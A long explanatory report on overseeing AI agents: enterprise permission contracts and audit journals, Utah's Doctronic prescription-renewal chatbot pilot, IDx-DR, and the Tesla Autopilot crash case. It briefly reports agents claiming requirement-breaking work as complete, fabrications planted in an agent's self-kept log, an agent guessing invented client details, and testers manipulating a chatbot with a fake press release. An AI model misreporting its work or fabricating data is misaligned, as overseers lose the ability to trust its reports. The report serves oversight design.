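| Routine work | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All other tasks | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Changes to the wrong record | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed further human input | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

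Even without the permission filter, the business software's own checks blocked every unauthorised action. Two changes to the wrong record, including a note added to the wrong client, still went through because the user had permission and the inputs were valid.

Sohail and Haider also report that the full system was 13.5 times as fast as manual work. They took the manual figure of 81 seconds per action from industry benchmarks and did not time anyone.

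### Does more freedom cause more failure?

Sohail and Haider conclude that giving the model more freedom led to more failures, and they attribute this partly to error messages. When a user asked for a new client called Acme, the full system's error message listed the missing email address and phone number, and the model asked for them. Without validation, the model received only a general failure message and guessed different values until its third attempt succeeded. Sohail and Haider count that task as completed, but the record may contain invented contact details, so the total of 17 may be too high.

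Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On six tasks only one version succeeded, and each time it was the one with all its checks. If the checks made no difference, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. But this assumes the tasks are independent, and tasks of the same kind may have failed for the same reason. On tasks with several steps, the unchecked version approved its own plan within 10 milliseconds and sent all the actions in rapid succession. Making it wait until a client had been created before starting the client's invoice might have solved the problem without human approval.

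The absence of unsafe changes in 25 tasks is limited evidence of safety, because a system that made such changes in 10% of tasks would still have about a 7% chance of making none (0.9²⁵). Sohail and Haider reply that repeating the tests would add nothing, since code enforces the permissions whatever the model produces. That is reasonable if the code is correct, but it does not apply to ambiguous names, where the full system asked for clarification in only three of four cases.

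They also chose the tasks themselves, and they never switched the checks off one at a time, so each check's contribution is unknown. They argue, reasonably, that a weak model makes the safety result more convincing. But a weak model may exaggerate the benefit to the completion rate, because a better one might ask which John the user meant without being forced to.

A second deployed system had similar results and weaknesses. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) tested their own 85-tool design on 50 tasks with a mid-tier model. Compared with ordinary software interfaces, the design raised the completion rate from 64% to 88% and reduced the share of tasks that needed human help from 22% to 6%, but took about 50% longer. It lets the model write "downtown branch" instead of an exact identification number, and errors from invented identification numbers fell from 14 to two.

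*PolicyGuide* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with an added verifier that guides the agent through a company's written policy. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose by 42 percentage points in telecoms and 16 in airline bookings, but did not clearly change in retail.

### Work that nobody foresaw

In Sohail and Haider's experiment, more freedom meant fewer checks on the same six contracts. But giving an agent more possible actions seems to help it complete more tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 729 tasks in three business platforms. Agents limited to predefined tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, compared with 73% to 79% for agents with a terminal, where they could write and run their own code. One agent with predefined tools had to order an iPad. It found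 the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead.

A longer list of tools does not necessarily solve this. The limited agents did worst on the platform with 83 narrow tools and best on the platform with seven general ones. A single tool that could send any request to the platform closed most of the gap, but a company would struggle to write a useful contract for a tool that can do almost anything.

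A terminal can outperform even tools built for a particular company, which could be better than the off-the-shelf ones Bechard and colleagues used. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built 60 tools for a simulated software company, but newer models scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher with a terminal alone. On a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks, the terminal's advantage over the benchmark's own tools was five to seven points. Mak and colleagues recommend a terminal where a company can isolate it, and a fixed list of tools where security or compliance rules require one. The design agency could therefore let an agent analyse a copy of its invoices freely, but use contracts for changes to the real ones.

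### Permitted but unwise actions

A contract also cannot ensure that a permitted action is sensible. If the employee misreads an email and asks the agent to cut John's invoice from £4,500 to £450, the request passes every automatic check.

A limit on the size of each action would reduce the damage. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on what one action may cost without human approval, however confident the agent is, and another ceiling on the total over a period. With ceilings of £500 per change and £5,000 per day, the agency's agent would need approval for the £4,050 reduction, but could still make ten bad £500 reductions in a day without it.

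Even a sensible action can have effects that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which also causes the database to create a notification. Their system holds the changes back, compares them with what the company approved, and cancels them if they differ. In tests on 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change and let all the correct runs through. It would not help with John's invoice, because the employee approved exactly the change that the agent made.

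### Decision journals

If John's invoice is wrong, the agency needs to know who asked for the change, what the model proposed and which checks the proposal passed. In their test, Sohail and Haider logged each proposal, refusal, confirmation and completed action, and linked all the events in a task with one identifier. They also recorded how long each plan waited for confirmation.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a fuller record called a decision journal. The pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and the journal serves the second. An entry for John's invoice might look like this:

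| What the journal records | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Employee 14, billing workspace, version 3 of the contract |
| Input sources | The employee's sentence, and invoice 2203 for £4,500 |
| Reasoning | "The user wants to correct the March total" |
| Policy conditions | May edit invoices: yes. Valid amount: yes. Needs confirmation: yes |
| Human decision | Employee 14 confirmed after two seconds |
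| Resulting action | Invoice changed to £450 |

A separate activity journal lists the agent's tool use and intermediate outputs. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they have not tested the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

The reasoning is the least reliable part of the entry because it is the agent's own account of itself. The business software should also record the result directly instead of asking the agent for it. In an experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents broke the requirements in 23 of 56 trials and reported all 23 as complete. When the researchers gave them the exact requirements, violations fell to eight, but the agents still reported six of those as complete.

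A journal also has to be complete. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that saves each decision before telling the agent to proceed, and returns no decision that it cannot save. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and found that none of the decisions it had returned were missing from the journal. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk, the system lost seven decisions to crashes in five runs.

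The damaged records still passed their integrity check. They used a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous one, so the check detects altered entries but not entries missing from the end. Saving entries first limited each customer organisation to about 58 decisions per second on Shaw's laptop, which is more than enough for invoices. An entry also does not prove that the action happened, because 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them.

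The agency should keep the journal in its business software, outside the agent's own software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain revealed none of them, while a separate log revealed all 28.

### The cost of contracts and of review

Contracts are expensive to write but cheap to use, so they suit frequent actions. Suppose an engineer who costs $80 an hour needs 16 hours to write and test one, so it costs $1,280. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people spent 33 seconds on each request when they saw the most informative prompts. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a review of that length costs about 37 cents. The contract therefore costs as much as reviewing about 3,500 requests. At 100 requests a day, it pays for itself in seven working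 weeks. If employees request the action only twice a week, the contract would take more than 30 years to pay for itself, even without maintenance.

Systems that use contracts still need review. Pan and Hou's system requires approval for 20 of its 85 tools. Contracts and reviewers catch different mistakes. A contract blocks every negative amount, whereas a tired reviewer may let one through. But a reviewer who knows John's account might question the £450.

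AI can make contracts cheaper to write. In *ActPlane* (2026), agents turned 607 written policies into enforceable rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents per policy, compared with an estimated $11 per rule for an engineer. Most of those policies were simple. *Contract2Tool* (2026) used a model to write contracts from documentation and records of past use. Agents completed 98% of tasks with these contracts and 99% with reference contracts. In *NOMOS* (2026), automatically written rules for airline bookings did no worse than handwritten ones, though the sample of 50 tasks was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

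The company still has to check the contracts, because a mistake in one affects every request that uses it. Sohail and Haider left some default values out of their contract for updating clients, which caused five validation failures in a row before they fixed it. They noticed because the system kept rejecting valid requests. If they had left out a permission test instead, they might not have seen an error message.

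## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting people ask a chatbot to renew some of their prescriptions. The chatbot, run by Doctronic, may renew only drugs on a fixed list, much as an enterprise agent may take only the actions in its contracts. Doctors are meant to check every renewal at first and a small sample later. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that no doctor was required. About seven months later, doctors were still approving each renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

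State law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a limited trial. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The first 12 months ended in October 2026, and any extension needs the state's consent.

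### Which medicines, and what the patient is asked

The signed list has 192 drugs in nine classes, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, contraceptives, and blood thinners. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which treats headaches.

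The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list includes metformin and statins even though the memorandum notes that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins. This weakens the office's argument that Doctronic does not need patients' full medical records because the list already omits the drugs for which those records matter most.

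A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity.
2. They send a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
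5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The chatbot must refer a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the answers conflict, or if the patient's condition seems complicated or suggests harm from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement mentions safety thresholds but gives no numbers for them, whereas the kidney system deferred according to a calculated confidence interval. The chatbot can be cautious. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes how it refused to renew a normally eligible drug for a reporter and sent the reporter to a video call.

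Renewal by AI depends heavily on what patients know about their own health. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who takes lisinopril to lower it, but the software cannot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed stricter rules for three blood-thinning drugs. The chatbot would ask about signs of bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

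### How the review shrinks

| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to phase two, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

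Grouping drugs by class can still leave few prescriptions for the high-risk ones. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner, so most of the 250 prescriptions in that class could be for aspirin. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum number for each high-risk drug.

Every month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also provide a random sample of cases with the patients' identities removed, and report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. However, a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company that renewed the drug.

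### What 250 clean renewals would prove

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no errors. If each renewal has the same chance p of being wrong, the chance of n correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a run that good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 250 renewals, this gives about 1.2%.

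| Renewals without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,950 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,190 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |

Completing 250 renewals without a mistake would therefore be good evidence that the software errs in fewer than one case in 20, but it would provide little evidence about rare, dangerous errors. If the software made a life-threatening error once in 1,000 renewals, it would still have a 78% chance of completing 250 without one.

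The bound also assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, 250 apparently clean renewals are compatible with an error rate of 2.4%. The bound applies only to similar patients and drugs, and to the version of the software that the doctors checked.

Sampling in phase three would not reliably find rare errors either. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals in a month and five are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. Doctors would do better to check all renewals of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the rest.

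### What the doctors found

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

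A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors was satisfied in 97% of cases. This figure favours the software, because a second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. Neither doctor was satisfied in the remaining 3%, which is more than twice the 1.2% bound for a clean run, though a doctor who wants more information has not necessarily found a harmful mistake.

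Doctronic's signed agreement lists its rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum, so whether the right figure is 91% or 97% does not determine if it passes. Utah was stricter with Nolla Health, whose app it authorised in October 2026 to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. Nolla must reach 95% agreement and have no serious adverse events before it can move to the next stage, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic would meet that 95% threshold if the right figure is 97%, but not if it is 91%.

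Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers judged each case on the information the chatbot had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask an important question, two doctors could agree on a renewal and both be wrong.

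Before the trial, Doctronic offered a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its software's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. The patients had new complaints, and planning their treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside security testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops would block controlled drugs. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot with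 a fabricated press release. Because that chatbot is not the live renewal system, the test does not prove that anyone could obtain a prescription this way.

### Who is insured and who is liable

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we will take the risk". In its terms of service, however, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises renewals as free, so the limit for many patients would have been $200.

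The state's May memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, companies in the programme must now carry insurance that covers AI or set aside their own funds, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients keep their usual right to sue.

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. The name guarantees less than it appears to, because the state promises in the agreement not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This promise is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, and it reduces the risk of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

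The agreement also exempts the software from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic must log each decision point, so an injured patient may have to get the evidence from the company they are suing. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries to patients.

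### Doctors' objections and missed medicines

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association also warns that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

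The state refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phase three. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

Supporters reply that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also says that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. Doctors in busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, so a careful chatbot might well ask more questions than they do.

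The death figure overstates what the trial could achieve. It includes deaths among people who forget their tablets or cannot afford them, and a free renewal does not make the drug cheaper. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he includes cost in that share. After three months, the state reported anecdotes about convenience and multilingual support, but no robust evidence of benefit yet.

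The comparison with pharmacists also has limits, as noted in the memorandum. A pharmacist can see the patient and may know them. Doctronic is also meant for treating long-term illness, where old records and recent tests are most useful. The state therefore proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but still serve those who decline both.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. This seems right, because Doctronic could have run its software on past requests and had independent doctors judge the results without putting any patient at risk.

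### IDx-DR, an earlier autonomous system

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Law professor Sara Gerke raises the same question about FDA regulation of Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

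The FDA has reviewed an autonomous medical system before. In April 2018, it cleared IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs. The system then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

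Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial in 2018. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 had analysable results. An independent reading centre determined who had the disease, using more detailed images than IDx-DR received.

| | IDx-DR found disease | IDx-DR found none |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people with more than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| 621 people without it | 65 | 556 |

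The test detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The published paper gives figures of 87.2% and 90.7%, respectively, after adjusting for how the trial recruited patients.

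IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, while 250 error-free renewals would rule out an error rate above 1.2%. But the evidence for IDx-DR was better than Doctronic's. Its trial took place before the product went on sale, had numerical pass marks, and compared the system with an independent diagnosis instead of the opinion of the company's own doctors. A clinic could therefore decide whether an 87% chance of detection was better than the alternative, which for many patients was no eye examination.

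IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, also accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as instructed, and bought malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for taking the photographs properly and following up on referrals. The American Medical Association has supported this approach since 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

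### Updates after approval

The FDA cleared IDx-DR as a "locked" system, which does not learn from the patients it screens. That avoids Matthias's problem of a machine that changes itself after delivery, but it also slows improvements, because a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Congress created an alternative in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using it for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device's intended use stays the same. For example, the maker of an eye-screening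 system might plan to support a second camera and commit to a minimum sensitivity on photographs from it. Using the system to detect a different disease would require a new review.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is looser. It allows for regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but does not require an updated version to repeat phase one. Oskowitz has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because doctors found it overcautious. If Doctronic did this after 250 clean renewals, the 1.2% bound would apply to the old version, while patients would be using a new one that refers fewer cases to a doctor.

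## Driver and manufacturer liability after a Tesla Autopilot crash

The maker of IDx-DR agreed in advance to take responsibility for its system's diagnoses, whereas Tesla holds the driver responsible for whatever the car does on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami partly disagreed with Tesla, finding it 33% responsible for a crash that killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The company owes about $243 million unless its appeal succeeds.

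### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office, a journey of about 100 miles. He had switched on Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to trial, gives these facts:

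1. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph.
2. A message told him that cruise control would not brake while he did this. Autosteer kept steering.
3. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.
4. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It did not sound a warning or brake.
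5. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert.
6. The car crossed the T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. He later accepted that it was his job to stop at the sign, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

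### Driving automation levels and shared control

SAE, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere), and three of them matter here.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road all the time and correct the system |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
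| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if it has to | Nothing while the system is driving |

Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was a human on the loop.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant for. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

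Blame is hard to divide because either McGee or the car might have prevented the crash. The car was travelling at 62 mph, or 91 feet per second. If McGee had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, 2025) reports that the car's data showed it detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet.

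If the car could brake at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, it would have needed about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph. It could therefore just have stopped in time by braking as soon as it detected the Tahoe 170 feet away. A warning at that distance would have come too late, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled another 136 feet before braking. The plaintiffs also said that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. A warning then might have been enough, since reacting and braking would take about 296 feet. McGee's speed mattered too, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and is 1.9 times as long at 62 mph as at 45.

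The jury's 33% was a judgement about how badly each party had behaved and how much that behaviour had contributed to the crash. A percentage of fault can't be derived from this arithmetic.

McGee's use of the accelerator also makes it harder to say who was in control. Pressing it stopped cruise control from braking, but both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed partly engaged because he never pressed the pedal by more than 20%. They disagreed about whether emergency braking still worked. It is easier to say who was in control in a separate crash in Texas. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

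### The case against Tesla

The plaintiffs were Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The jury considered whether Tesla had designed the car badly and failed to warn drivers properly.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: geofencing, which would have used the car's location to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads; a camera to check that the driver was watching the road; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

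The monitoring argument is the strongest. Tesla's system checked for hands on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored its warnings, the system recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that one of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

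The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of overselling Autopilot. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

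This argument is a weaker explanation of McGee's own conduct, because there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, though he had probably watched online videos about the car. One of the plaintiffs' experts also admitted having no empirical data showing that the name confused drivers.

### Tesla's defence

After the verdict, Tesla called the case a "fiction" about a driver who had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. In its post-trial motion (Tesla (2025)), Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause of the crash because he was speeding, had overridden the cruise control, and knew the stop sign from driving that road every week.

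Tesla also argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Emergency braking systems at the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. If they had reacted to objects off the road, they might have braked for nonexistent hazards and caused other crashes. More than 70 models had driver assistance, but only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing. Tesla says the Cadillac was different because it allowed hands-free driving.

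This is a good answer to the claim about emergency braking, because Florida law judges a product by the technology available when it was made. It is a weaker answer to the claim about geofencing, because federal investigators had recommended after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 that manufacturers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not respond.

Tesla's argument hardly answers the complaint about strikeouts, because Tesla could have suspended a driver whose misuse it was already recording without inventing anything new. Tesla also points out that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. But he was looking for his phone at the time, so that fact mainly shows how little the monitor could detect.

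Causation is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The jury had to decide, with no way to test the answer, what a habitually careless driver would have done with less help from the car.

Tesla had usually won or settled such cases. Marquette University Law School notes that this was the first in which the victim was outside the car. Benavides Leon was standing beside a parked car and, unlike drivers who sue after misusing Autopilot, had no conduct of her own to explain.

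### How the damages add up

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla owes only its own share of these compensatory damages:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and imposed them on Tesla alone:

$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

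McGee's 67% share comes to $86.4 million. He was not a defendant in this trial, so the verdict does not require him to pay it, and Tesla does not have to cover it. The plaintiffs had already settled with him for an undisclosed sum, and unless that sum was very large, they will not recover most of his share.

Punitive damages make up 82% of the award against Tesla, so the total depends much more on them than on how the jury divided fault. If the jury had found Tesla only 10% responsible but awarded the same punitive damages, the total would still have been $213 million. Before the trial, Tesla rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune).

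Both sides had agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla counts only its own share, while the plaintiffs count the whole award. On the plaintiffs' reading, the cap is three times $129 million, or $387 million, so the $200 million in punitive damages stands. Tesla has also argued for lower limits.

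| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | None | $42.6m |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

### The appeal and later settlements

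In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, whose latest entry is from July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla's best chance of reducing the $243M verdict may be to challenge the punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred such damages in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash from 2019, because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew the system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Tesla argues that the two cases are essentially the same. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia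 support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems failed in the Florida Senate in March 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict will deter innovation, because a company that adds one safety feature may have to pay damages for not adding others. That is a real risk if juries expect technology that nobody sells. The argument is less persuasive when a company is accused of letting drivers keep misusing a feature, since suspending those drivers from using it would not have made the car less advanced.

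Tesla has settled other cases since then. In September 2026 it settled one over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine, killing the driver, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. Such settlements may compensate families sooner than a trial would, but Tesla does not have to explain publicly what its system did.

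### Who held the crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer packs its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot, which is the car's audit log, and sends it to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs requested the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and had never received the complete file, but the file had been there since the night of the crash.

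Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the snapshot came to light. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot, but other evidence contradicted this and Tesla withdrew his account. In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers from the police and hired a hacker to examine a copy of the data. Within minutes he found the snapshot, marked for deletion, and a message confirming that Tesla had received it.

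The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file, while Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy". Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

At the trial, Tesla said the file proved that an attentive driver would have had time to stop, while the plaintiffs said it proved that the car had detected the danger without warning McGee. Even when a log establishes what a system detected and did, a jury still has to decide what the system should have done.

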